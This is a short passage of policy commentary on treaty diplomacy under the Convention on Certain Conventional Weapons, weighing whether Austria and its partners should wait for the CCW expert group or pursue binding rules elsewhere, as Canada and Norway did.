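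Under the CCW's new mandate, the treaty's sponsors must decide whether to wait for the expert group or negotiate elsewhere. Løvold thinks states that are serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Canada and Norway each acted within months of a failure there. If Austria and its partners wait until the end of 2028 to see what the expert group produces, the talks will have delayed a treaty, even if every delegate took part in good faith.
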